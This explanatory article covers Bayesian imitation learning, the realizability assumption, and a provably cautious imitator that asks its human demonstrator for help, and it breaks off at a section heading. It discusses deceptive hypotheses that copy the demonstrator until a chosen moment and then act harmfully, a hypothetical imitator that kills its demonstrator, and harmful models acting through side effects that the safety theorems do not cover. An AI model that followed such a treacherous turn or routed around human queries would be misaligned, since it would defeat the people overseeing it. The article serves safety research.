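# Safety guarantees for Bayesian imitation learners and their dependence on realizability

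## Bayesian imitation, realizability, and the bounds that ordinary prediction gives

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from records of what a person did in various situations. The system gets no score or statement of the goal. It uses the records to predict what the same person would probably do in a new situation. Engineers have used the method for self-driving cars, helicopter flight and video games. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) treats language models, which learn to continue text, within the same framework.

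Bayesian imitation interests AI safety researchers because a system that does what a trustworthy person would have done is about as trustworthy as that person. A Bayesian imitation learner is one way to make "what the person would have done" precise. It assigns a probability to each of many models of the person, updates those probabilities as it observes the person, and acts as the models predict. Mathematicians have proved that some learners of this kind stay close to the person they imitate. The proofs assume that one of the models is exactly right, an assumption called realizability. Researchers dispute whether this assumption could hold for a human being, and how much of the guarantee remains if it doesn't.

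### The parts of a Bayesian imitator

The demonstrator is a human, and the imitator is a learning system that acts in the demonstrator's place and should reproduce the demonstrator's actions. At each time step, one of them acts and the environment returns an observation. The history is the record of everything up to that point. The demonstrator and the imitator each have a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history.

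Policies can be random, since a person may answer the same email differently on different days. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) also lets a policy depend on the entire history, so the demonstrator can pick up new habits or get tired.

The hypothesis class is the set of demonstrator models to which the learner gives positive probability before it has any data. The starting probability of a model π is its prior weight, w(π), and the weights sum to 1. Each time the demonstrator acts, the learner multiplies every model's weight by the probability that model gave the action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1, which gives the posterior. In the 2022 paper, the learner updates only on the demonstrator's actions, because the imitator's actions carry no information about the demonstrator.

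A small example shows the arithmetic. The demonstrator is a clerk who deals with invoices one at a time. She can pay an invoice, hold it for a check, or wire the money to a stranger. The learner has three models of her:

- π₁ pays with probability 0.9 and holds with probability 0.1.
- π₂ pays or holds with equal probability.
- π₃ behaves exactly like π₁ for 99 invoices, and from the hundredth onwards wires the money to a stranger.

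The clerk pays the first invoice.

| Model | Prior weight | Probability it gave to "pay" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.577 |
| π₂ | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.192 |
| π₃ | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.231 |

The products sum to 0.78, and dividing each by 0.78 gives the posterior. This sum is also the probability that the Bayes mixture assigned to payment before it happened. The Bayes mixture is the average of the three models' forecasts, weighted by each model's current weight. For the second invoice, it assigns payment a probability of 0.82. A learner could instead keep only the model with the highest posterior weight, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) model. Here that is π₁, which assigns payment a probability of 0.9.

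### Realizability

Realizability is the assumption that the true demonstrator policy is in the hypothesis class. It is also standard in non-Bayesian learning theory, and Foster and colleagues state it for any class of policies from which a learner picks.

In a Bayesian setting, realizability means that the true policy has positive prior weight. Bayes' rule multiplies weights, so a model that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the demonstrator does. The size of the true policy's prior weight also matters, because it appears in the error bounds. A weight of one in a trillion satisfies realizability but gives far looser bounds than a weight of one half.

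Using an enormous class makes the assumption more believable. Cohen and colleagues suggest all programs that compute a policy in time proportional to the length of the input, with prior weights that halve for every extra bit of program length. This class is infinite, but it can be enumerated, which is all the mathematics requires. It is still unclear whether any such program matches a human exactly. Cohen and colleagues count the assumption among the main weaknesses of their results, and expect any computational model of a demonstrator to differ somewhat from the demonstrator. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, call the presence of the truth in the class "essential in general", though they add that a model close enough to the truth can also suffice.

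### The log(1/w) bound

Grant realizability, and the mixture has a remarkably strong property with a short proof. Write π* for the demonstrator's policy and ξ for the mixture. Let the demonstrator act for n steps. Multiply together the probabilities that the mixture gave to her successive actions, and the updates cancel in such a way that the product is a plain weighted average over the models, with the prior weights:

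ξ(a₁…aₙ) = Σ w(π) · π(a₁…aₙ)

No term in the sum is negative. Dropping every term except the true one therefore leaves something no larger:

ξ(a₁…aₙ) ≥ w(π*) · π*(a₁…aₙ)

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, calls this property dominance. The mixture gives any sequence of actions at least w(π*) times its true probability. Rearranging and taking natural logarithms,

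ln [ π*(a₁…aₙ) / ξ(a₁…aₙ) ] ≤ ln [ 1 / w(π*) ]

The left side concerns a single sequence. Its average over the sequences that the demonstrator would produce is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For distributions p and q over actions, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a)/q(a)]. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the figure for the whole sequence splits into one figure per step:

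Σₜ E[ KL( π*(·|hₜ) ‖ ξ(·|hₜ) ) ] ≤ ln [ 1 / w(π*) ]

where hₜ is the history before step t and E is the average over histories that the demonstrator produces. The number of steps does not appear on the right. If the true demonstrator has a prior weight of 1/1000, the expected divergence over all of time is at most ln 1000, or 6.9 nats (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits).

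Bayes' rule gives a more intuitive reason why the total is finite. The ratio of the probabilities that π* and ξ assign to the observed actions equals the posterior weight of π* divided by its prior weight. Whenever the mixture ξ predicts worse than π*, the weight of π* rises. That weight starts at 1/1000 and can't exceed 1, so the ratio can't exceed 1000, which limits how much worse than π* the mixture can predict in total.

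From this bound, Poland and Hutter derive a cap on the expected number of steps at which the mixture's probability for an action is off by more than some margin. The cap is ln(1/w) divided by the square of the margin, so for w = 1/1000 and a margin of 0.1 it is about 690 steps, however long the sequence runs. Hutter also gives a high-probability version for a closely related distance, in which the chance of exceeding ln(1/w) by 10 or more is below 1 per cent.

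He also bounds the loss from decisions, provided the loss at each step lies between 0 and 1. If a forecaster who knew the truth would lose 100 in total, and w = 1/1000, a forecaster who relies on the mixture would expect to lose at most about 188.

In a class with continuous parameters, no single parameter value has positive weight, only a density, and Hutter's bound grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a model with one parameter, going from a thousand steps to a million adds about 3.5 nats. The bound on the total therefore grows without limit, but the average per step still goes to zero.

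### The price of picking one model

The MAP model's bound is much weaker. The mixture's total error is at most ln(1/w), but Poland and Hutter can only bound the MAP model's total squared error by 21/w. For a weight of 1/1000, these bounds are 6.9 and 21,000. If weights halve for each bit of program length and the demonstrator's shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the mixture's bound is roughly 693 nats, while 1/w has about 300 digits.

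An example from the same paper shows that the gap is real, not the result of a loose proof. A demonstrator always presses 1, and the class has 1,000 equally weighted models. One is correct. Each of the others presses 1 until its switching step and 0 from then on, with one model switching at each successive step. After any number of 1s, the surviving models are tied. If ties go to the survivor that switches soonest, the MAP model wrongly predicts 0 at the next step and is eliminated, and this happens 999 times in a row. Poland and Hutter analyse a variant that chooses a model separately for each possible next symbol. It does little better, giving 0 and 1 even odds at each of those 999 steps, for a total squared error of 499.5.

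The mixture's total squared error in this case is about 1.3, and its KL divergence sums to 6.9 nats, exactly the log(1/w) bound. The timing of the error is a concern. The mixture at first assigns probability 1/1000 to a 0, but this probability grows as wrong models are eliminated and the remaining models gain weight. At step 999, after 998 correct presses of 1, only two models are left, and the mixture assigns probability 1/2 to a 0. The log(1/w) bound limits the total error but not when the worst error occurs.

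A MAP model can also rule out outcomes that can occur. Suppose a fair coin has two candidate models with equal prior weight, one that gives heads and tails equal probability and one that gives tails probability one. If the first toss is tails, the MAP model is the one that always predicts tails. It gives heads zero probability, so the KL divergence from the truth to the model is infinite. The mixture avoids this failure because the true model keeps some weight. The failure matters in practice because, as Poland and Hutter observe, many common methods can be viewed abstractly as approximations to MAP prediction, including a neural network with a penalty against overfitting.

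### From prediction to action

So far the learner has only predicted the demonstrator's actions, and its predictions have had no effect on what happens. An imitator acts on its predictions, and the bound then guarantees much less than it seems to, because it averages over histories that the demonstrator produces. Once the imitator takes an action the demonstrator would not have taken, the resulting history may be one that never occurs under the demonstrator. The models can be badly wrong about such a history even if no earlier error revealed the problem.

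The direction of the KL divergence is a separate problem, and it arises even on the demonstrator's own histories. Suppose π₁ is the true model of the clerk. After 99 invoices the evidence has nearly eliminated π₂, but the ratio of π₁'s posterior weight to π₃'s is still 5 to 2, because those two have made identical predictions every time. At the hundredth invoice, an imitator that samples its action from the mixture wires the money to a stranger with probability 2/7, or 29 per cent, although the clerk would never do so.

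The bound holds throughout. The divergence from clerk to imitator at that step is ln(7/5), about 0.34 nats. The first 99 steps contribute about 0.36, and the total is ln 2, about 0.69, which is the most that a prior weight of one half permits.

KL divergence can stay small here because it weights each log ratio by the probability under the first distribution. When the demonstrator comes first, an action she never takes has weight zero, and it raises the divergence only by taking probability away from other actions. When the imitator comes first, the divergence at the same step is infinite. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that a Bayesian imitator can be relied on only to have a small KL(demonstrator‖imitator). Safety requires a small KL(imitator‖demonstrator), because the concern is that the imitator will do things the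 demonstrator doesn't. Dominance is one-sided in the same way, since it gives a lower bound on the probability of everything the demonstrator might do but no useful upper bound on the probability of anything else.

### Compounding error

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical result on what happens when a predictor starts to act. The result covers episodes of fixed length T, after each of which the environment resets. The learner trains on situations that the demonstrator meets, and in those situations it picks the wrong action with probability ε per step. If it only ever met such situations, it would make about Tε mistakes per episode. But a single mistake can put it in a situation the demonstrator never met, where its training doesn't help and it may keep making mistakes until the episode ends. The first mistake can happen at any of the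 T steps, with probability ε at each, and can lead to mistakes on up to T further steps, so the bound on the extra cost is T²ε.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem and note that no better bound holds in general. They also report an exact count from an earlier example by Kääriäinen, in which the learner predicts a sequence from its own previous outputs. The expected number of mistakes there is T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2. One process with this count is a yes-or-no sequence in which an error flips every later output, until a second error flips them back. For an error rate of one in a thousand the numbers are:

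| Steps T | Mistakes if errors did not spread (Tε) | Mistakes in Kääriäinen's example | Upper bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

Over a thousand steps, a learner that is right 99.9 per cent of the time on the demonstrator's own histories gets more than a quarter of its actions wrong, and the bound no longer rules anything out.

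Foster and colleagues later showed that part of the quadratic growth comes from how the older analysis measures error. They consider learners that minimise the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the learner assigns to the demonstrator's action, and they compare entire episodes instead of separate steps. If the demonstrator is deterministic and follows the same rule at every step, the shortfall in total reward grows only in proportion to T. It also scales with the logarithm of the number of policies in the class, which equals ln(1/w) when all policies have the same prior weight.

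For random demonstrators, the quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, though a condition that makes wrong actions easy to recover from can remove it. Any practical model of people treats them as random demonstrators, so the favorable results apply only partly to them.

All of this relies on restarts. Over a thousand episodes, an allowance of 6.9 nats averages 0.007 per episode, and two distributions that close are hard to tell apart. Without restarts there is only one episode, and 6.9 nats in one episode allows an imitator that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing what the demonstrator was certain to do. In the 2022 paper, Cohen and colleagues compare a driving agent that gets a new car after every crash with one that has a single car. They also mention a sales representative who emails clients, because a relationship with a client can't be restarted.

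### Deceptive models

The model π₃ in the clerk example is a deceptive model, meaning a hypothesis that predicts well until a chosen moment and then predicts a harmful action. Such models are why good average prediction does not satisfy safety researchers. No amount of ordinary data from before that moment counts against a deceptive model, and a single action at that moment may be enough to cause the harm. The essay *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* uses the phrase "treacherous turn" for the corresponding event in a trained system, which performs well in training and then competently pursues unwanted goals once it is in use. The word "deceptive" need not imply intent, since a program with a misplaced "if" statement could behave the same way.

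A rich hypothesis class contains deceptive models. Cohen and colleagues (2024) take any model in a class of programs and build a second one that copies it until some event that has not happened yet, then follows a different policy. The second program is longer than the first by the number of bits needed to describe the event and the new policy. If that is 20 bits, its prior weight is at least about a millionth of the original's. The two programs make the same predictions until the event, so the ratio of their weights stays constant until then, however long training lasts. The same construction applies to the true model, so realizability does not keep deceptive copies of it out of the class.

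It is disputed whether deceptive models would ever hold enough weight to matter. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine several arguments that advanced imitators could cause human extinction, including the argument from deception, and conclude that they are flawed. Guarding against deceptive models does not require knowing how common they are, however. The post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which announced the 2022 results, proposes that the imitator ask the demonstrator for help whenever plausible models disagree about what she would do.

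## The case that an imitator which asks for help is provably safe

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues present an imitation algorithm that asks for help and prove five theorems about it. The imitator is pessimistic, giving each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns it. With the remaining probability, it queries the demonstrator, who then chooses the action herself. The main theorem shows that if an event would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, it stays unlikely when the imitator acts for her. The imitator also queries her less and less often.

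Assuming realizability, the theorems show that safe imitation is possible in principle. But their constants are so large that they give almost no usable figure for how safe a particular imitator would be.

### One life without restarts

The results on compounding error in the previous section all rely on episodes that start afresh. Cohen and colleagues found the same reliance in all the earlier formal work on imitation that they reviewed. An engineer could try training the imitator in a simulation, which can restart as often as necessary. But Cohen and colleagues doubt that this would work for tasks like client relations, because no simulation would anticipate everything that real clients want.

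Their own setting has a single history that never restarts, even for training. The environment and the demonstrator can both be random and can depend on the whole past. The sets of possible actions and observations are finite. The hypothesis class can be any finite or countably infinite set of policies. The only substantial assumption is realizability.

A random demonstrator makes learning harder because a surprising action usually doesn't rule out a model, so the learner has to weigh evidence over many steps. If the demonstrator were deterministic, the learner could rule out a model after a single wrong prediction.

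The imitator also has no separate training and deployment phases. It starts with little data and queries often, then gradually takes over. This requires somebody to remain available indefinitely to answer queries.

Engineers had already built imitators that ask for help. In a 2019 experiment by Menda and colleagues, the imitator deferred to the demonstrator when the imitators in an ensemble disagreed enough with each other, which made it more robust. All the experiments of this kind that Cohen and colleagues describe took place in environments that restart.

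### How the imitator chooses an action

At every step the imitator does four things:

1. It computes the posterior, using only the steps at which the demonstrator acted.
2. It selects the top set, the models with enough posterior weight to count.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives to that action, and takes the action itself with that probability.
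4. These lowest probabilities usually sum to less than 1. With the remaining probability it queries the demonstrator.

The caution parameter α decides who gets into the top set. The imitator ranks the models by posterior weight. A model enters if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. Suppose there are four models, with α = 0.05:

| Rank | Posterior weight | Combined weight so far | Ratio | In the top set? |
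|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.33 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.09 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | No |

With α = 0.1 the third model would drop out, and with α = 0.01 the fourth would get in. The top set has at most 1/α members, because the model at rank n holds at most 1/n of the combined weight of the top n models. At α = 0.05 the limit is 20 models, even if the class is infinite.

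The clerk from the previous section shows the other two steps. After she pays the first invoice, the posterior weights of π₁, π₂ and π₃ are 0.577, 0.192 and 0.231, and all three models are in the top set at α = 0.05. For the second invoice they predict:

| Action | π₁ | π₂ | π₃ | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Hold | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wire to a stranger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

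The last column sums to 0.6, so the imitator queries the clerk with probability 0.4. If π₁ is the true model of the clerk, the total probability is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.86 for payment and 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.14 for a hold. The imitator never wires money to a stranger, and it holds slightly more invoices than the clerk would, since her own probabilities are 0.9 for payment and 0.1 for a hold.

At the hundredth invoice, π₃ switches to giving the wire transfer probability 1 and the other actions probability 0, while π₁ gives the transfer probability 0. Each action's minimum probability across the policies is therefore zero, so the imitator is certain to query the clerk. The clerk pays or holds the invoice as usual, and the weight of π₃ falls to zero. An imitator that sampled from the Bayes mixture would have made the transfer with probability 29 per cent.

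Queries can become rare and still catch a model that switches late, because disagreement between models triggers them. The imitator has no reason to ask for help while a deceptive model predicts the same actions as the true one, but it asks when their predictions differ. When a commenter raised the issue under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post in which Cohen announced the results, Cohen replied that the queries become infrequent but remain well timed.

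All of this fails if the true model is outside the top set. The same commenter described a case with 10 billion models of equal weight. Each wrong model represents an agent that behaves normally until the demonstrator is distracted, and then kills her. With α = 10⁻⁴, the top set can hold only 10,000 models, so the true model has one chance in a million of being among them, and the imitator would almost certainly kill the demonstrator without asking first. With α = 10⁻¹¹, all 10 billion models are in the top set and the imitator asks first.

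The commenter added that a dead demonstrator answers every query with no action, so after the killing the imitator would learn to do nothing. By the paper's definitions, it would then be imitating the demonstrator correctly.

### A simulated travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the algorithm in a small simulation. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and has three clients who sometimes ask for a restaurant. For each request she answers four yes-or-no questions: whether the restaurant should have many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties, and a look that suits Instagram. Her answers are random because the clients like variety. The probability of a "yes" is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the question. Twelve probabilities describe her completely, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible demonstrators, and the hypothesis class contains all of them.

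Mistakes are permanent in this world. A client leaves once the recommendations fit another pattern more than 100 times better than the one the client wants. For example, a client who insists on a Michelin-starred restaurant every night leaves after one dinner at a restaurant without a star. Clients rarely leave when the demonstrator makes all the recommendations.

The researchers set α to 10⁻¹⁴ and ran the simulation 20 times, for 32,768 steps each. The imitator averaged 486.75 ± 52.63 queries per run, or about 1.5 per cent of steps, and no client ever left. Only three steps in eight contain a request, and on the rest every model predicts that the demonstrator will do nothing, so the imitator asked for help with about 4 per cent of requests.

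An example from step 1,000 shows how cautious this setting is. One possible recommendation for the second client was a starred, photogenic restaurant with few vegetarian options and no unfamiliar dishes. The best-supported model gave that combination a probability of 0.22. The imitator instead used 0.11, which came from another model in the top set, even though the evidence made that model about four million times less likely than the best-supported one.

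The simulation is an easy test because the true demonstrator is in the class by construction and none of the models is deceptive, since each keeps its twelve probabilities fixed for the entire run. The result shows that the imitator copes with ordinary uncertainty about a demonstrator without asking for help too often. The simulation doesn't test whether the imitator catches a model that switches late, so that claim depends on the theorems.

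### Why the true demonstrator stays in the top set

Cohen and colleagues assume realizability throughout, but the five theorems depend on it in different ways. In the table, w is the prior weight of the true demonstrator policy π*.

| Theorem | What it limits | Where realizability enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited querying | How often the imitator queries, over all time | The limit contains 1/w and is infinite if w is zero |
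| 2, truth in the top set | The chance that π* ever leaves the top set | A model with no prior weight can never enter |
| 3, convergence | The gap between the imitator's own choices and the demonstrator's | Holds only while π* is in the top set |
| 4, KL bound | KL(imitator‖demonstrator) over the first t steps | Holds only while π* is in the top set |
| 5, preserving unlikeliness | The imitator's probability of a rare event | Holds only while π* is in the top set |

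Safety therefore depends entirely on Theorem 2. Under this theorem, the probability that the true policy stays in the top set forever is at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true policy's prior weight. If w is 0.01 and α is 0.0001, the probability is at least 99 per cent.

The proof follows one number, the reciprocal of the true policy's posterior weight. A high reciprocal means that the learner has nearly dismissed the truth. When the imitator acts on its own, the posterior doesn't change and neither does the reciprocal. When the demonstrator takes an action a, Bayes' rule multiplies the reciprocal by ξ(a)/π*(a), the mixture's probability for the action divided by the true one. The demonstrator takes action a with probability π*(a), so the average of this factor is

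Σ π*(a) · ξ(a)/π*(a) = Σ ξ(a) ≤ 1

where the sum runs over the actions that she might take. On average, then, the reciprocal never goes up. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a supermartingale.

In the clerk example, the true model π₁ starts with weight 0.5, so the reciprocal of its weight is 2. If the clerk pays the invoice, the weight rises to 0.577 and the reciprocal falls to 1.73. If she holds it, the weight falls to 0.227 and the reciprocal rises to 4.4. She pays nine times in ten, so the expected reciprocal is 0.9 × 1.73 + 0.1 × 4.4, which is still 2.

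A gambler who starts with 100 dollars and plays fair games without credit has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever holding 10,000 dollars. The same bound applies to the reciprocal. With w = 0.01 the reciprocal starts at 100, and the true policy cannot leave the top set at α = 0.0001 unless the reciprocal reaches 10,000. In general, the chance that the true policy ever leaves the top set is at most (1/w) ÷ (1/α), which is α/w.

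The bound stays the same no matter how many other models there are, and even if they are deceptive or coordinated. But the argument requires realizability, because if w = 0, the reciprocal is infinite from the start.

### Why the queries fade

Write θ for the probability that the imitator queries at a given step, and |A| for the number of actions. Theorem 1 states that

E[ Σₜ θ(hₜ)³ ] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

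where hₜ is again the history before step t, and the sum runs over all of time. Since the sum is finite, the query probability must shrink towards zero. The total number of queries may still be infinite.

The proof begins with an easier problem, in which the learner sees every action the demonstrator takes. Cohen and colleagues average the predictions of the n models with the highest posterior weight, in proportion to those weights, and show that the total squared error of this average is at most 6/w + 3 for any n. The prediction of the model at rank n can then be calculated from two averages, one over the top n models and one over the top n − 1. If that model has enough weight to be in the top set, this calculation magnifies the errors of the averages by a factor of at most 1/α. The squared error therefore grows by a factor of at most 1/α², and summing over at most 1/α models gives 1/α³.

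All the models in the top set must therefore converge on the truth, which means they also converge on each other. The lowest probabilities they assign to each action then sum to nearly 1, leaving little probability for queries.

The real imitator has a harder problem because it sees the demonstrator act only when it queries. When models in the top set differ enough to produce a query probability of θ, the squared error is of order θ², but the imitator observes the demonstrator's action with probability only θ. The product is θ³, which is why the theorem has a cube.

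Theorem 1 doesn't guarantee accuracy, since an imitator that never asked for help would also satisfy it. Theorem 3 does. While the true policy is in the top set, the lowest probability that any policy in the set gives an action is at most the true probability. These shortfalls add up to no more than the query probability θ, so the imitator's own choices come close to the demonstrator's as queries become less likely. For the clerk's second invoice, the imitator's own probability of paying is 0.4 below hers, which equals the query probability. The formal limit on the cubed distances is the limit from Theorem 1 divided by 1 − α/w.

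Cohen and colleagues point out that any two of the first three theorems would be uninteresting without the other one. For example, an imitator that always queried the demonstrator would copy her perfectly but save her no work.

### Fairness

The last two theorems compare whole courses of events and need a further condition, which the paper calls fairness. An environment is fair if it responds the same way to an action whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. A demonstrator is fair if her behavior doesn't depend on which earlier actions were her own.

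No guarantee would be possible without fairness. If clients cancel their contracts whenever they discover that a machine wrote to them, even a word-perfect imitation of the demonstrator leads to different events than the demonstrator's own messages would.

The condition may be harder to meet than it looks. A clerk who handles one invoice in a hundred may pay less attention than one who handles them all, and then she isn't fair in this sense. Commenters on the announcement raised a physical version of the problem. Even when a computer and a person select the same action, the physical events differ, because the computer also draws power and gives off heat. One commenter noted that the theorems do not cover a harmful hypothesis that acts through such side effects of computation instead of through the imitator's output. Cohen agreed that the point was worth noting.

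### From one step to a whole history

An action can come about in two ways. The imitator may take it, with a probability that is at most the true one, π*(a), provided the true policy is in the top set. Or the imitator may query, with probability θ, and then the demonstrator takes the action with probability π*(a). Adding the two gives

total probability of a ≤ (1 + θ) · π*(a)

The clerk's second invoice reaches this limit. Her probability of a hold is 0.1, θ is 0.4, and the total probability is 0.14.

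An action that the demonstrator would never take has π*(a) = 0, and any multiple of zero is zero. So while the true policy is in the top set, the imitator never takes such an action. This holds from the first step, however large the constants in the theorems are. It is the method's strongest guarantee, and the Bayes mixture lacks it. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues later proposed the principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do" for restraining a reinforcement learner, a system that learns to maximise a reward.

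For actions that are merely unlikely, the factors multiply across steps. Over twenty steps with a query probability of 0.4 each, the combined factor can reach 1.4²⁰, or about 840, so an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the demonstrator could have a chance of about 1 in 1,200. The combined factor stays moderate only if the sum of the query probabilities is moderate, but Theorem 1 limits the sum of their cubes.

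The sum of the query probabilities can be far larger than the sum of their cubes. If the query probability at step t is 1/√t, the cubes add up to about 2.6 over all time. The probabilities add up to about 2,000 over the first million steps, which makes the product of the factors about e¹⁹⁹⁰. The strongest bound Theorem 1 implies on the sum of the probabilities is that its expected value grows no faster than t^(2/3).

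Theorem 4 turns this into a limit on the KL divergence from imitator to demonstrator over the first t steps, given that the true policy stays in the top set:

KLₜ ≤ t^(2/3) · [ |A| · (24/w + 12) ]^(1/3) / [ α · (1 − α/w)² ] − ln(1 − α/w)

The imitator is the first argument of the divergence, which is the order that safety requires. The average divergence per step goes to zero, since t^(2/3) grows more slowly than t. The total can grow without limit, so the probabilities of events over a long period may still increasingly differ between the imitator and the demonstrator.

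Theorem 5 addresses rare events directly. Let p be the probability that some bad event happens within t steps if the demonstrator acts the whole time, and let s stand for the right-hand side of Theorem 1. The probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true policy stays in the top set is at most

t² s / [ ln( t² s / 27p ) − 3 ln ln( 1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / 3p^(1/3) ) ]³

This limit goes to zero as p does, but only as the inverse cube of the logarithm of 1/p. The proof is difficult mainly because Theorem 1 limits queries only on average. A very unlikely course of events might involve far more queries than average, and the rarer the bad event, the larger the excess can be. The proof has to allow for this at every value of p.

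Earlier guarantees for imitators assume a limit on how bad any outcome can be. Under that assumption, raising the probability of an event from 1 to 2 per cent matters about as much as raising it from one in a billion to 1 per cent. Cohen and colleagues consider this a mistake, because people usually have good reasons for keeping the probability of certain events as low as one in a billion. Theorem 5 does not require a limit on harm.

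### What the bounds come to in numbers

The figures that follow are arithmetic on the formulas. Take two possible actions, a true policy with a generous prior weight of 0.01, and α = 0.0001. The limit in Theorem 1 is

2 × 10¹² × 2,412 ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁵

Because a query probability can't exceed 1, even an imitator that queried at every step would stay within this limit for the first 4.8 quadrillion steps, or about 150 million years at one step per second.

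Theorem 5 is less useful. Its limit on a probability is informative only if it is below 1, and at t = 1 this requires p to be below roughly e^(−170,000), a decimal with more than 73,000 zeros after the point. To limit the imitator's probability to 1 per cent, p would have to be below about e^(−784,000). The requirement gets stricter over longer periods, and at a thousand steps the exponent is about −17 million. No event that anyone worries about has a probability this small unless it is impossible.

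For short periods there is a much better limit. Since θ is at most 1, the imitator can at most double the probability of an action at each step, so over t steps the probability of a bad event is at most 2ᵗ times p. With these parameters, this limit is tighter than Theorem 5's for more than 10¹⁶ steps. But for an event with a one-in-a-billion chance under the demonstrator, it exceeds 1 after 30 steps and so gives no protection. Theorem 5 is useful for the long run, but neither limit is useful between 30 steps and then.

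Theorem 2 gives usable numbers, but none of the safety results apply if the true policy leaves the top set. With α/w = 0.01, this may happen with a probability of up to 1 per cent, so the theorems can't put the overall chance of a disaster any lower. Reducing this bound to one in a million means making α 10,000 times smaller, which makes the limit on queries 10¹² times larger.

The simulated travel agency suggests that the algorithm performs much better than its bounds guarantee. The simulation has 17 possible actions, counting "do nothing". If all 531,441 models start with equal weight, Theorem 1 limits the sum of cubed query probabilities to about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The imitator made fewer than 500 queries.

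In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a commenter asked for a stronger guarantee, that the chance of catastrophe under the imitator is at most 1 + ε times the chance under the demonstrator, for some small ε. Cohen believed that the method could achieve this but had not proved it. He was 75 per cent confident that his nearest result was loose because of the proof technique, not the algorithm. The paper, however, leaves open whether the dependence on α can be improved.

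The bounds can be improved only so far, because in the worst case the number of queries has to grow in proportion to 1/w, as the error of the MAP model does. In the earlier example of 1,000 models that switch one after another, the imitator would need a separate query for each wrong model.

Cohen and colleagues argue informally that things will often go better than that. An operator could let the demonstrator act alone for the first N steps and use the resulting posterior as the new prior. If, at each step, models with half of the remaining weight confidently predict the wrong action, the true model's weight doubles. Twenty doublings would take it from one in a million to nearly 1. This would help a lot against models that are merely wrong, but not against deceptive ones that make no errors during those N steps.

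### The claim of a formal solution

The title of the announcement refers to inner alignment, the problem of ensuring that a training process does not settle on a model with goals of its own. A mesa-optimizer is a model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Cohen claimed that the theorems limit what any mesa-optimizer in the hypothesis class could accomplish, because whenever its predictions depart from the demonstrator's behavior, they also differ from the true model's predictions, and the imitator asks for help.

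One commenter, who said he had coined the term "inner alignment", at first objected that this assumed the problem away, because nobody knows how to guarantee that a trained model is a perfect Bayesian. Another commenter pointed out that Bayes' rule plays the role of the training process here, and that the models it selects among can be anything, including agents with bad intentions. The first commenter accepted this and became more enthusiastic about the work, but he still thought most of the danger came from the ways actual training methods differ from Bayes' rule.

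I think this exchange gets the scope of the result about right, and Cohen described it in similar terms.

 

When a commenter worried that an ensemble of neural networks might share the same errors, Cohen agreed and said he claimed a solution only "in theory (i.e. for idealized Bayesian reasoning)".

Cohen also argued that realizability is less far-fetched for imitators than for other learners. An imitator only has to model one person, and a computer can be larger than the person it models, whereas a learner that models the whole world has to contain a model of something larger than itself.

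Another commenter objected that an imitator can't do much better than the person it imitates, so developers would have a strong incentive to build something else. One proposed remedy is to train in rounds, with each new imitator learning from a person assisted by the previous imitators. Cohen expected the bounds to carry over from one round to the next, but to grow each time.

Cohen and colleagues make a modest claim for their imitator, which their abstract describes as having "the notable distinction of being relatively 'safe'". They name the realizability assumption and the need to choose α well as main weaknesses. They hope later work will address realizability, and find it plausible that even without it, an imitator would avoid a bad event if the best approximation to the demonstrator in the model class gave that event a low probability.

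The choice of α depends on w, the prior weight of the true demonstrator. They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but nobody knows w, and they have no general advice on estimating it. Overestimating w can leave the true policy outside the top set, while underestimating it leads to more queries. Because α must be smaller than w, the limit on queries grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. If the true policy in the example above had a prior weight of 0.00001 instead of 0.01, and α shrank in proportion, the limit would rise from 4.8 × 10¹⁵ to 4.8 × 10²⁷.

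## The case that the true demonstrator has too little prior weight

Cohen and colleagues' theorems hold for any positive prior weight w on the true demonstrator, but safety requires more queries as w falls. This is because Theorem 2 protects the true model only if α is well below w, and a smaller α means more queries. Someone could therefore accept realizability and still deny that it helps, because w may be so small that no human could ever answer all the queries. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised this objection in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*.

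### A query for every wrong model

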